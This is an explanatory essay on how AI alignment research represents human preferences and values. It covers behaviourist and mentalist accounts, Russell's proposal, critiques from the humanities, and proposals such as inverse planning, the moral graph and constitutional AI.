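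Dietrich and List defend their comparison of preferences to electrons by arguing that scientists ordinarily accept that the things their best theories refer to exist, unless they have reason to doubt the theories. The best theories of economic decisions refer to preferences and beliefs, so if economics is a normal science, economists should accept that these exist too. Dietrich and List are *functionalists*, who hold that what makes something a preference is its role in guiding action, just as a clock is whatever keeps time, whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

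Thoma replies with an example in which she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, although both are available. Her flatmate can easily explain that Thoma prefers the taste of coffee but wanted to keep calm for an important meeting on the second day. A decision theorist has more trouble, because her choices don't rank "coffee" and "tea" consistently. The theorist has to redescribe the outcomes as "coffee with no meeting today", "tea before an important meeting" and so on. To cover other mornings, the theorist may also have to include whether the milk is running out, whether Thoma is late, and whether she is trying to impress a visitor who drinks tea.

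Thoma concludes that the preferences in a decision-theoretic model differ from the ones we talk about in everyday life. Her flatmate's explanation cites general attitudes, such as liking the taste of coffee, that apply on many occasions. The model ranks very detailed outcomes, such as drinking coffee on a day with enough milk, time to spare and no meeting. On an ordinary morning she is half asleep, thinks only of coffee, and never forms an attitude to anything so detailed. It would be odd to say that such an attitude caused her choice, but she still chose intentionally, for a reason, and sensibly. If the theory applied only to choices made after weighing every detail, it would exclude most of what people do.

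She also doesn't think the detailed attitude would explain much if it did exist. Suppose a child swaps one mythical-creature card for another and says she did it "because I preferred it". We still don't know whether the new card completes a set, wins games or is just prettier. We might find out by watching the child's other swaps, but a behaviourist can also use that pattern to infer that she wants to complete her set.

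This is the most persuasive part of Thoma's case. She does not deny that people act for reasons, or that we should want to know them, but she leaves those reasons to be inferred afterwards, outside the model. This matters for people who build choice-based systems, because a recommender that goes straight from predicted swaps to the next card on offer skips the inference that a psychologist studying the child would make.

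Beck replies that functionalists can have all the benefits of black-boxing. They need not claim that preferences work like everyday desires or that people are conscious of them. Something in Thoma makes her choose coffee on ordinary mornings and tea before meetings, and Beck would call that whole mechanism her preference. The mechanism could be built differently in a pigeon, and economists could refer to it without knowing its details or doing psychology.

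Thoma anticipates this move and asks what it adds. If the preference is just whatever leads to the choice, it seems simpler to speak only of the choice. Beck answers by imagining that we watch her only on days without meetings. A utility function that always puts coffee above tea would perfectly summarise what she did, but it would be wrong about the mechanism, because a meeting would change her choice. A utility function taken as a claim about something in the person therefore rules out possibilities that a bare summary leaves open.

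Beck's answer works against anyone who defines preferences only by actual choices. Thoma's definition also includes what a person would choose, so she too can say that the coffee-only function is wrong. But something has to make it true this morning that the coffee drinker would switch to tea if she had a meeting, and the natural candidate is some feature of her present state, which brings the two views close together. Beck's version is still more useful to anyone who must predict choices in new conditions, because it gives them a reason to investigate the mechanism as well as observe more choices.

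### Can a preference explain a choice?

We often explain choices by preferences, as when we say that a diner ordered the falafel because she prefers vegetarian food. According to the *argument from causality*, behaviourists cannot give this explanation, because if her preference is her choosing, it amounts to saying that she chose the falafel because she chose it.

Some behaviourists answer that we can explain a choice by fitting it into a pattern. In 1949 the economist Ian Little compared such a pattern to a map of England, which explains the terrain even though mapmakers draw it only from the terrain. The comparison is helpful up to a point, because a map can show that a path is steep but not what formed the hill.

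Others suggest that one choice can cause another. Beck tests this idea with the independence axiom, under which someone who picks coffee over tea should also pick a chance of coffee over the same chance of tea. Suppose a woman who wants coffee reaches for it, but someone bumps her elbow and she picks up the tea. We would not expect her to start buying raffle tickets for tea. Whatever made her want coffee is unchanged, and without interference it would lead her to choose both the coffee and the chance of coffee.

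A better reply is that circumstances cause choices, and that a preference summarises which circumstances lead to which choices. On this view, the important meeting caused Thoma to drink tea. Beck agrees that this is often true, but thinks it misses something in a case from the philosopher Francesco Guala, in which neither Tony nor Vince gives money for the neighbourhood's Christmas fair. Tony expects that nobody else will contribute and is sorry that the fair won't happen, while Vince hates Christmas fairs.

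Tony and Vince have behaved identically so far. If the neighbours started to give, Tony would probably join in and Vince would not, and a behaviourist could record the difference then. But Tony's regret is already evidence of it. A mentalist can explain why, since we would expect regret from someone who wanted the fair and had given up on it. A behaviourist could learn from experience that people who express regret tend to contribute later, and could use that to predict what Tony will do. The organiser of the fair would do better to ask Tony what he regrets.

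### Deferring to people's own choices

Some economists who draw on psychology want to judge whether people are better off by "true utility", which measures how happy they are, instead of "choice utility", which their choices reveal. Gul and Pesendorfer also oppose this proposal, because they don't think it is the economist's job to second-guess people in this way. The standard they accept, which Dietrich and List describe as very thin, is whether a policy could give someone more of what they would choose without giving anyone else less.

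The moral argument for relying on choices is that it protects people from *paternalism*, which means overriding someone's decision for her own good. Suppose a woman moves her sick father into her home, and her reported mood falls and stays low. An adviser who measured only happiness would tell her to find him a nursing home. If she understands the alternatives and still wants to look after him, her choice reflects a duty that the adviser's measure leaves out. The argument is stronger when the adviser is a government or a company, which may have its own reasons for deciding what is good for her.

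Critics can accept all this and still deny that every choice deserves deference. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a bystander could pull someone back from a bridge he didn't know was unsafe without infringing his liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river. Taking the wasabi out of Sam's hand would be similar.

Paternalism also involves ignoring people's judgement, which they express in what they say as well as in what they do. Suppose a man watches videos until two every morning and asks the company to stop recommending them after eleven. If the company refuses because it believes his viewing record shows what he really wants, it overrules him while claiming to respect his choices. The anti-paternalist argument favours his request, because he made it after thinking about the matter. The argument therefore supports letting people control a system more than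 inferring their wishes from their clicks.

The person who arranges the options also influences what people choose. If a canteen puts salad by the till and soup at the far end of the room, deferring to the diners' choices partly means deferring to whoever arranged the room. There may be no neutral arrangement, so a manager cannot avoid influencing diners by promising to respect their choices.

### Russell's preferences over whole lives

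The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who heads the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks that AI systems should serve people's preferences, but he doesn't equate those preferences with people's behaviour. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he asks the reader to imagine watching two films, each showing in detail a future life she might lead, and saying which life she would prefer. He is concerned with preferences between whole lives like these, including everything in them that she might care about.

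Many of the alignment papers that Smart and colleagues reviewed use preferences without explaining why. Russell gives a reason in a passage that Gardels quotes in *Human-Compatible AI*. He uses "value" in a technical sense, for how desirable anything is "from pizza to paradise", but he prefers the word "preferences" because people otherwise suppose that he wants to install his own morality in machines. He thinks that would be a mistake, since nobody could get the values exactly right and errors might be catastrophic. He proposes instead that machines learn to predict, for each person, "which life that person would prefer", while treating their predictions as uncertain and incomplete.

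In the book, behaviour is the main source of information about these preferences, but a machine has to interpret it. Russell's example is the Go champion Lee Sedol, who lost a match to the program AlphaGo in 2016. Some of his moves guaranteed defeat, but they were mistakes, and it would be absurd to infer that he wanted to lose. In Dietrich and List's terms, Russell is a mentalist who relies mostly on behavioural evidence. He also counts speech as behaviour, so a machine could learn from what people tell it.

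Uncertainty gives the machine a reason to consult people. Suppose an assistant is considering a plan that it thinks Ana has a 70 per cent chance of valuing at 10 and a 30 per cent chance of valuing at −20. Going ahead has an expected value of $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20$, or 1, which is better than doing nothing. If it asks her first and drops the plan when she objects, the expected value is $0.7 \times 10$, or 7. Russell uses similar reasoning to argue that an uncertain machine would let people switch it off. This assumes that asking has no drawbacks and that Ana knows what she wants. A machine that became wrongly certain of her wishes would also lose its reason to ask.

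This position avoids most of the objections to revealed preference. Sam's wasabi is a mistake that the machine should try to recognise, and Marty's hopes about hurricanes count even though he never gets to choose. The difficulty is how a machine could learn so much about each person, rather than how it could store it all. Russell remarks that a separate model for each of the billions of people on Earth is not too much to ask, since Facebook already kept more than two billion profiles. But a profile built from clicks is far more useful for predicting which post someone will open next than for learning whether she would rather spend her life near her parents or abroad.

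Gardels had argued that no single set of values could suit everyone. Russell replied that an AI which maximised the sum of everyone's utilities would automatically reflect the variety in people's values. It would follow a group's preferences when its actions affected only that group, and would have to make trade-offs when groups disagreed, as any government would.

However, adding up utilities requires a common scale for different people, which the theorems do not provide. Russell also tells Gardels that your right to life outweighs another person's religious wish to kill you "every time". A sum of utilities would not guarantee this, because the wish could prevail if enough people held it strongly enough. To guarantee it, the machine would need a rule protecting life, in addition to counting everyone's preferences.

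## The case from the humanities against it

Russell proposes that machines learn everything a person prefers. Several critics from the humanities and social sciences reply that even a complete list of preferences would miss much of what people value, because it would leave out how people understand their own actions.

Suppose that throughout Lent, Ana fasts by choosing soup at the canteen over the lamb stew she loves, while Ben chooses the same soup to lose weight. The canteen's records show the same choices for both. If Ana lost her faith halfway through Lent and kept choosing soup out of habit, the records would not change, but she would no longer be fasting.

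The critics all argue that a record of conduct cannot settle what someone values, because what people value in an activity depends partly on how they interpret it, and people can interpret the same conduct in different ways. Most of the critics also hold that the interpretation is part of what the person values. Ana, for example, values keeping a fast, and her eating soup counts as keeping a fast only because of how she interprets it.

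Three of the main versions of this argument come from work on subjects other than AI. The philosopher Charles Taylor criticised political science, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson criticised economics, and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz wrote about how to study cultures. The philosopher John Tasioulas and the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff wrote about AI and digital platforms.

### Taylor on worthy and base desires

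In his 1971 essay *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*, Taylor described a human being as "a self-interpreting animal". He connects the idea with Wilhelm Dilthey and Martin Heidegger in *Self-interpreting animals*. On his view, the meanings in a person's life are inseparable from that person's interpretation of them. People can still be wrong about themselves, through self-delusion for example, but discovering the mistake changes them. If Ana realised that she had been fasting mainly to impress her aunt, she could not simply continue the same fast with a more accurate description of it.

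Taylor criticised a political science that tried to build on indisputable facts, such as how people voted and which survey statements they agreed with. He argued that marking a slip of paper counts as voting only where people share certain practices and some idea of what it is to choose freely. A survey of individuals will not find these shared meanings, because they are not opinions that individuals hold. The same objection applies to a behaviourist model that adds stated preferences to its data. If Ana ticked a box marked "religious reasons", for example, the tick would mean little to anyone who had never heard of Lent.

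Taylor's best-known idea on this subject is *strong evaluation*, which he set out in "What Is Human Agency?" (1977). In *weak evaluation*, a person asks only which option she wants more, as she might when choosing between a holiday in the mountains and one by the sea. In strong evaluation, she judges the desires themselves as worthy or base, brave or cowardly. Taylor's example is a man who overeats. He evaluates weakly if he objects to cake only because it will ruin his health and deprive him of other pleasures, and strongly if he finds his appetite degrading and wants to be someone who can control it. A pill that made cake harmless would remove the first objection but not the second.

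This argument applies to choice-based models because choices show at most which desire a person acted on. A desire can be strong without being worthy, so choices do not show what the person thinks is worth wanting. This is clearest when people fail to do what they value. If Ana gave in and ate the stew on every day of Lent, and was ashamed each time, the canteen's records would not show that she was trying to fast.

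*Charles Taylor*, from In Due Course, explains that Taylor wanted to go further than Harry Frankfurt, who had argued that people have desires about their own desires. Someone who wants to lose a craving just to save money has such a desire, but this is not what Taylor calls strong evaluation.

Taylor thought strong evaluators were more articulate than people who merely weigh their wants. One objection is that many people live by standards they could never put into words. A system that learned values from people's explanations would therefore serve articulate people best.

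### Anderson on ways of valuing

In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Anderson argued that people value things in different ways as well as to different degrees. We love our children, respect strangers, appreciate paintings and use lawnmowers. Each way of valuing has its own standards for what to notice, feel and do. A new lawnmower makes up for a broken one, but someone who felt the same about losing a friend would not have loved the friend.

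She objects that economists' single scale of value records how much someone values a thing but not in what way. When we value something only for its use, we can happily exchange it for anything that serves us better. A theory that puts everything on one scale therefore treats people, promises and landscapes as if we valued them only for their use.

One of her targets was the practice of pricing human life by the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs. A father may take such a job because he has to support his family, so it would be strange to treat his pay as a measure of what his life is worth. Similarly, the £3 an hour that hospice nurses gave up in the earlier example shows what they sacrificed to work there, but not that they would accept £4 to neglect a patient.

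Anderson accepts that people choose between unlike goods. A parent with little money, for example, may have to choose between a child's swimming lessons and the gas bill. But Anderson denies that this choice shows how much each is worth on a common measure.

Her distinction also helps explain what the reward model lost in the case of the two condolence notes, where the minority's objection was about respect.

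### Geertz on winks and twitches

Geertz's essay "Thick Description" (1973) borrows its central example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys each rapidly close one eyelid, one because of a twitch and the other as a conspiratorial wink to a friend. A camera would record the same movement. A third boy parodies the wink to amuse the others, and he might have practised first in front of a mirror. The thin description, that a boy contracted an eyelid, fits every case. A thick description includes whether he was twitching, winking, mocking or rehearsing.

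Geertz held that meaning is public, so a wink is not just a twitch plus a hidden thought. A boy can wink at a friend only because they share a code in which winking counts as a signal. An observer who knows the code can therefore tell a wink from a twitch, and learning such codes is much of what an anthropologist does in the field.

Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025), in *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, apply Geertz's distinction to AI. In one example, a music service can count a listener's clicks before she settles on a song, but its count doesn't show whether she is working or has friends round, or whether she likes the beat or the words. They think better metrics will not solve this, because a metric that covers millions of people has to describe them all in the same terms, and so discards the context that gave their actions meaning. They cite the Kula Ring, in which Trobriand Islanders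 crossed dangerous seas in small boats to trade necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. A ledger of those trades would miss their point, because the objects symbolised achievement and social standing.

Unlike many critics, Kommers and colleagues want to use language models to fix the problem. Thick description used to require a trained person for every case, but a language model could produce it in bulk. Their main suggestion is to adapt *qualitative coding*. A researcher studying distress on social media might write a paragraph on how people punctuate when they are enraged, and assistants would then score each post from 0 to 3. In their version, a language model would write a new definition for each situation and apply it, while professional coders check some of the results.

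This is practical, but its result is a number from 0 to 3. A system that acted only on that number would again rely on a thin description, though a better informed one.

### Tasioulas's humanistic ethics

Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, makes the most direct attack on treating ethics in AI as the satisfaction of preferences. He argues that computer scientists and economists have made this their default ethics, and he takes Russell as his chief example. He objects that adding up preferences could justify feeding a few Christians to the lions if enough Romans enjoyed the spectacle, and that preferences can come from prejudice, false information or adaptation to oppression. He holds that ethics includes asking what we ought to prefer, and says Russell's book reaches that question only in its last few pages. In a reply to him, the philosopher Shannon Vallor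 treats asking this question as part of intelligence, which she says includes discovering "what is good to want".

The first element of Tasioulas's alternative is *pluralism*. Well-being includes achievement, understanding, friendship and play, and morality includes justice, charity and the common good. He thinks these values are often *incommensurable*, so some options are better than others but none is best. Teaching may suit someone better than surgery without being the one right career for her. This amounts to denying the completeness axiom. Pluralism also leads him to criticise Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein for treating bail decisions as predictions of whether the accused will abscond or reoffend. A judge may also consider how serious the charge is and who depends on the accused, so two judges who decide differently may both be reasonable.

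Tasioulas's second element is *procedure*. A cancer patient may not care whether a person or a machine makes the diagnosis, as long as it is accurate. But Tasioulas thinks a defendant sentenced by a robot judge loses something even if the sentence is less biased than a human judge's. The machine shares no life with the defendant and cannot answer for its decision as a fellow citizen can. It may also be unable to give reasons that the defendant could recognise as reasons for sending him to prison.

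The third element is *participation*. Tasioulas thinks people live well by successfully doing worthwhile things, many of them at work. If well-being were just a satisfied state, a government could provide it by putting a happiness drug in the water supply. If AI eliminates jobs on a large scale, a guaranteed income will not make up for the loss unless people can find what work gave them in art, friendship, play or religion.

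Only the argument from pluralism is mainly about how to represent what people value. The arguments from procedure and participation are about who should act and decide, and they would apply even to a machine that understood everyone perfectly. They are good arguments against replacing judges and workers with machines, but they don't show that a model based on choices describes those people badly.

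### Zuboff on platforms and Skinner

In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Zuboff accuses digital platforms of reviving Skinner's programme for managing behaviour. She argues that companies such as Google collect more data about their users than they need to run their services, and use the surplus to sell predictions of what people will do. The most reliable way to predict behaviour is to influence it, so competition pushes the companies from watching people towards steering them. One of her examples is the mobile game *Pokémon Go*, whose makers charged businesses for drawing players to their premises.

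Skinner called for a "technology of behaviour" and regarded freedom and dignity as obstacles to it. Zuboff thinks the platforms have built this technology and share his indifference to what actions mean to the people who take them. For example, a restaurant that pays a game company for each player's visit pays the same whether the player came to chase an imaginary creature or to treat her sister to lunch.

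The resemblance is real, but it does not show that the developers' methods derived from behaviourism, which had at most a loose influence on those Seaver studied. Skinner also wanted to redesign society for the good of its members, whereas the companies Zuboff criticises want revenue. Her objection is largely to their business model, so most of her argument would not apply to a public library that used the same software to recommend books without advertisers. Taylor's and Anderson's arguments would still apply.

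### What engineers are asked to change

The Alan Turing Institute's white paper *Doing AI Differently* (Hemment, Kommers and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to turn such criticism into instructions for engineers. It proposes that humanities scholars help design AI systems as well as comment on them afterwards. It recommends that engineers train language models on conflicting interpretations of the same subject and keep track of the setting in which someone asks a question. It also recommends that systems show when a matter is ambiguous or has several legitimate readings, instead of answering in one apparently neutral voice. Finally, it proposes replacing single-score rankings with richer tests and looking for ways of learning that do not mainly consist of minimising a loss.

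Some of these requests are much easier to meet than others. The white paper's section on healthcare proposes that patients review and annotate the transcripts that software makes of their conversations with doctors. A hospital could do that now, and it would get the patient's own account into the record. It would be harder to stop training models to minimise some measure of error, because every trained model described so far in this reference learns that way and the white paper does not offer a worked-out alternative.

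Hemment, Kommers and colleagues call their programme high-risk and accept that much of interpretation is hard to formalise. Two of their supporting claims are weaker than the programme itself. They wrote that the performance of AI models was levelling off, but models have improved rapidly in 2026. They also credit the Chinese company DeepSeek's success to employing humanities scholars, without comparing it with how the company would have done without them.

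British and Canadian research councils have since offered some funding. They held a workshop in Montreal in February 2026 and invited participants to apply for up to five grants. According to UKRI's *Artificial intelligence humanities sandpits*, £780,000 was available for teams in Britain and C$1 million for teams in Canada. Projects had to start by October 2026 and may run until March 2028, so it is too early to judge them. They are supposed to develop working prototypes with "measurable improvements" in interpretation, which will require deciding how to measure it. UKRI's *Shaping AI design through the humanities* also warns that AI that interprets people better could manipulate them better, or displace curators and cultural analysts.

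The foundation Schmidt Sciences has funded work through a separate institute for the humanities and AI. *Announcing a New Grant* (Piper, 2025) describes a project on AI's cultural and historical reasoning, which is close to the white paper's aims. But the awards are meant to speed up humanities research with AI, according to the Princeton Humanities Council's *Meredith Martin, Two Former Council Scholars Awarded Grants from Schmidt Sciences* (2026), and better tools for literary scholars would not change how a recommender represents its users.

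The same group of researchers has since concentrated on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. In *Computational hermeneutics*, Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) recommend tests that run over several exchanges, involve people as well as machines, and take account of the culture in which someone will use the answer. They do not test these principles, but they cite benchmarks by others that already follow some of them. One uses more than 10,000 human annotations to assess what people in different cultures expect. Another compares the social norms that Chinese and American viewers apply to AI-generated videos.

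### Behaviour as evidence

None of these arguments shows that behaviour is bad evidence. Geertz told anthropologists to attend to it closely, because people express their culture in what they do. Anyone who concludes that the boy winked will point to more behaviour, such as his friend's grin and what the two did next. A defender of choice-based models can therefore say that the camera stopped too early. A longer record of Ana's life would show her going to church on Ash Wednesday and eating stew again at Easter.

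The critics can answer that the extra records need interpreting too, since only someone who knows about Lent would see a fast in those dates. This is a strong argument against relying on a table of clicks, but a weaker one against relying on a language model. A model trained on a great deal of writing about Lent would probably infer that Ana was fasting, and might even infer that she was trying to impress her aunt.

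The missing interpretation matters more for some uses of the model than for others. A manager deciding how much lamb to order needs only an accurate forecast of what people will eat. If he wants to know whether to tempt Ana with a free portion of stew, a forecast is not enough, because she might eat it and wish he had never offered. The critics' case is therefore strongest against people who treat the predicted choice as the measure of what is good for the person choosing.

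### Which interpretation is right?

A developer told that choices are the wrong measure will want to know what to use instead. Taylor argued in 1971 that one interpretation is better than another if the people who hold it can make sense of both positions, while their opponents understand only their own. He admitted that this argument will convince only those who already hold the better view. Geertz complained that interpretive work tends to escape systematic assessment, and he expected progress to come more from sharper debate than from agreement. Neither answer is much help to an engineer who has to choose between two versions of a system by a deadline.

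Kommers and colleagues offer something closer to a test in *Meaning Is Not A Metric*. They would judge a description by how well it keeps the context of an event. But they concede that one cannot know in advance which context to keep. Ana's religion matters to her lunch and the weather probably does not, but one must already understand what she is doing to know that.

Tasioulas's procedures are easier to check. A court can find out whether a defendant received reasons he could understand and whether an accountable person made the decision. Developers can also apply his pluralism by ruling out the bad options and leaving people to choose among the rest, though they would still have to decide where to draw the line between the two.

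The critics also disagree about whose account of a person should be final. For Taylor, people who delude themselves cannot be the final authorities on themselves. Anderson treats ways of valuing as social norms that people can challenge and defend with reasons. Kommers and colleagues want to combine the views of participants and experts without favouring either. They think a good account needs both a gambler's talk of slot machines and hitting it big and an AI researcher's description of the same situation as a bandit problem with sparse rewards. They do not explain what to do when the two conflict.

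The best reply from defenders of choice is that Ana made the choices in the record of her lunches, thin as it is, while an interpretation belongs to whoever writes it. If the canteen's software decided that her fast was an eating disorder and told her employer, she would have been better off if it had recorded only that she likes soup. Kommers and colleagues acknowledge that a state could use automated interpretation to police what people think, and that their own proposal could impose one way of seeing on everyone. To the objection that the problem is political, they reply that political solutions first need technology that supports them. That is doubtful for recommender systems, since a company that ranks posts by predicted replies could know exactly why its users were furious and keep ranking posts the same way.

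In *To the shoemakers and the ship-builders*, Tasioulas puts politics first, arguing that citizens should decide such questions together and that humanities scholars must open their own discussions to the public. He admits that philosophers have often encouraged the formal, systematising ethics he opposes. In June 2024, his institute at Oxford helped hold a day of talks in Athens on AI and Aristotle, which about 500 people attended. The event was a reasonable way to start a debate, but it did not give anyone control over an AI system.

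His answer also depends on people wanting to take part. In his 2022 essay, Tasioulas cites a poll in which 51 per cent of Europeans favoured replacing at least some of their members of parliament with AI. He reads this as disillusionment with democracy, and he may be right. But citizens who are free to decide how AI should govern them could also choose to leave that decision to AI.

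## Proposals to model reasons and values as well as choices

Some AI researchers accept much of this criticism but still want formal models, because a system that serves millions of people has to represent them somehow. They propose to model more than a person's choices, such as the limits of her planning, what she attends to when choosing, or the reasons she gives. A canteen system of this kind might record that Ana takes soup and also that she is keeping a fast.

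### Four assumptions about preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe the approach these researchers want to replace. They call it preferentist and divide it into four theses. Most work on alignment assumes at least two of them, and the first is close to what Smart and colleagues found in most of the 94 papers they reviewed.

| Thesis | Main objection | Proposed replacement |
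|---|---|---|
| People act to satisfy their preferences, apart from some noise, and a utility function can represent those preferences | People make systematic mistakes, and may have no single scale for their values | Models of people with limited time and memory; separate scales for separate values |
| A rational agent maximises expected utility, so AI systems should too | Rationality does not require a consistent ranking of everything, and the theory is silent on which preferences are acceptable | Systems whose preferences are consistent only within a task, or which reason about what they ought to prefer |
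| An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences | Preferences change, and conflict from one setting to another | The standards of the system's task or role, such as those of a good assistant |
| An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences | The total may not reflect people's welfare or what is morally acceptable | Standards that the people affected could agree on, different for different systems |

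Russell's proposal fits the third and fourth theses, although he would not infer preferences from behaviour as simply as the first suggests.

A model that keeps values on separate scales can leave some options unranked. Suppose a student scores three careers for time with her family and for usefulness to others. Teaching gets 8 and 6, surgery gets 3 and 9, and a third job gets 2 and 5. A single utility function has to rank teaching above surgery, below it or equal to it. A model with two scales can rule out the third job, which scores lower than the other two on both scales, and leave the student to choose between teaching and surgery.

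The proposals about roles would have an AI system meet the standards of its role rather than simply satisfy its users' preferences. Suppose nearly every student in a class wants a tutoring program to do the homework. On the preferentist view, the program should refuse only if the students have some stronger preference, perhaps for passing the exam. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead hold the program to the standards of a good tutor.

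A role can have bad standards. For example, schools once expected good teachers to cane their pupils. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards. They do not show that such negotiations would succeed, and they present their paper as a research agenda with arguments too brief to be decisive.

### Learning from a planner's mistakes

The noisy choice rule behind most reward models treats mistakes as random slips, which become rarer as they become more costly. But someone who plans only a few steps ahead can easily make an expensive mistake if the cost comes later. *Inverse planning* takes this into account. The model works out how a person with a given goal and a limited ability to plan would act, and then reasons backwards from the person's actions $a$ to the goal $g$:

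$$P(g \mid a) \propto P(g) \sum_d P(d)\, P(a \mid g, d).$$

Here $d$ is how far ahead the person plans, which the model has to guess as well.

Suppose Ben has four eggs and wants to bake either a cake, which needs three, or biscuits, which need none. He fries two eggs for breakfast and then takes out a cake tin. A kitchen robot initially treats the two goals as equally likely. It expects someone making a cake to take out the tin 90 per cent of the time, and someone making biscuits to do so 10 per cent of the time, perhaps to reach the tray behind it. It also expects someone making biscuits to fry eggs for breakfast half the time.

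If the robot assumes that Ben plans perfectly, it might allow only a 2 per cent chance that he would fry eggs he needed for a cake. The cake then has a weight of $0.02 \times 0.9$, or 0.018, and the biscuits $0.5 \times 0.1$, or 0.05. The robot calculates a 26 per cent chance that Ben wants a cake, and fetches the biscuit recipe. Now suppose it allows a 60 per cent chance that Ben did not think beyond breakfast, in which case he would fry eggs half the time whatever he meant to bake. The chance that he would fry eggs he needed for a cake rises to $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.02$, or 0.308. The chance that he wants a cake rises to 85 per cent, so the robot can tell him that he is an egg short.

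This only works if the robot has a good account of Ben's limitations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that researchers could list every human bias, and note that a system that learned biases from data would need some constraint on which errors are possible. They favour *resource rationality*, the assumption that people make fairly good use of limited time, memory and attention. Ben's mistake fits this assumption, because planning a whole day's cooking before breakfast is rarely worth the effort.

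People also simplify the comparison itself. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) models how people decide which of two patients should receive a kidney. In earlier interviews, some people cared whether a patient had any dependants but not how many, while others just counted the facts favouring each patient. The model therefore learns how a person edits each fact, for example by ignoring it or applying a threshold, and then combines the edited facts using a fixed rule such as Bradley-Terry.

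Suppose a woman chooses a patient with one dependant over a patient with none 88 per cent of the time, but chooses a patient with four dependants over a patient with one only half the time. A standard linear model gives every dependant the same weight, so the second difference counts three times as much as the first. If we fit the model to equal numbers of both comparisons, it predicts that she will choose one dependant over none only 54 per cent of the time, and four over one 61 per cent of the time. A model with a threshold can match both of her figures.

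On real and simulated kidney decisions, Cousins and colleagues' models were at least as accurate as earlier ones, and a reader can see which rules they learned. But the rules don't show why a person follows them. A hospital would have to ask the woman whether she thinks the number of dependents is irrelevant as long as the patient has some, or whether she ignores it to save effort and would want it counted if she had longer to think.

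### Values as what people attend to

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) asks what people pay attention to when they choose, because people asked directly about their values often answer with a slogan or a single word. Following Taylor, it defines values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it is intimate enough for a proper talk, but only the second criterion expresses something she values.

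They tried this with 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country in age, sex and political affiliation. OpenAI funded the first trial, according to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*. Each participant considered how a chatbot should answer one of three messages. These came from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks what she should do, a parent whose son refuses to do his homework, and someone asking which weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

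The language model GPT-4 then interviewed the participant. If she began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it could ask about her own choices or about someone she admired, and what she or that person had paid attention to. It put the answers on a *values card*, which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. About 97 per cent of participants got a card.

The cards made some disagreements less stark. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) describes participants who at first wanted the chatbot to tell the girl not to have an abortion because of what the Bible says. On reflection, they focused on whether she could consult trusted mentors with more life experience. Other participants focused on whether she could make her own choice without anyone imposing an agenda. A chatbot could help with both, although it could not both recommend an abortion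 and advise against one.

Participants also read short stories by GPT-4 in which someone moved from one card's value to another's. They said whether that person had become wiser. Where a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first card to the second. The result, which they call a *moral graph*, had 85 values and 100 arrows.

To find the wisest values, they used PageRank, which Google's founders developed to rank web pages by the links between them. If one participant judges B wiser than A, and another judges C wiser than B, C gets some credit for both judgements. One value, "informed autonomy", came from a woman who had considered having an abortion. It rose to the top of this ranking during the trial, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes.

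The process took most people about 15 minutes. About 89 per cent felt it represented them well, and a similar share thought the graph was fair even if their own value did not come out as the wisest. Participants endorsed values from other messages about as often as values from their own message (38.3 and 38.2 per cent of the time), which suggests that the values apply beyond the message that prompted them.

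These results are encouraging for such a short exercise, but the method made agreement more likely. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change in the stories look like a gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the graph. A useful follow-up would show other participants the same pairs of values in stories where the change runs the opposite way.

The interview also limits what can appear on a card. Participants who believe that abortion kills a child may consider this the most important fact about the girl's decision, but their cards would leave it out and record only what they attend to when giving advice. Participants who began with ideological statements were as likely as the others to say that their values expressed what they cared about. This is some reassurance, but people can recognise a card as their own without noticing what is missing.

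### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues treat the moral graph as one example of a *thick model of value*, a model built on some account of what values are and how they fit together. They compare such a model to a grammar, which constrains how people form sentences but not what they say. A thick model might include only values that matter for their own sake, or only norms that a community actually practises. It might also include tests of whether a value holds up from many points of view or corrects an error in the value it replaces.

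Suppose a man tells an AI assistant that he wants to get healthier so that he can keep up with his children. A utility function could assign high values to both his health and time with his children. A thick model would also record that he wants to be healthy for the sake of that time, which would help the assistant recognise the problem with a training plan that takes up every weekend.

Edelman and colleagues suggest learning norms from collective behaviour that individual desires do not explain. For example, if ten people all take the largest apple at home but leave it on the plate at one another's dinners, their shared restraint suggests a norm. A passing fashion could produce the same pattern, so the model would need more evidence, such as whether the others disapprove when someone takes the largest apple.

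Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical" and note that few implementations exist. The moral graph is the most developed of their examples. Others, such as brokers who would pay AI companies according to how much their customers' lives improved, are a long way off. Edelman and colleagues' open questions include how to measure such improvements without inviting manipulation.

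### Values written as text

AI companies have mostly taken the simpler approach of describing in ordinary language how they want their models to behave. In *constitutional AI*, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers give a language model a list of principles and have it use them to choose between answers. Its choices then help to train the chatbot, as human annotators' choices would. *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (Klingefjord, 2024) criticises such principles as vague. It cites an instruction in a constitution for Anthropic's chatbot Claude to choose the response that most encourages "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood".

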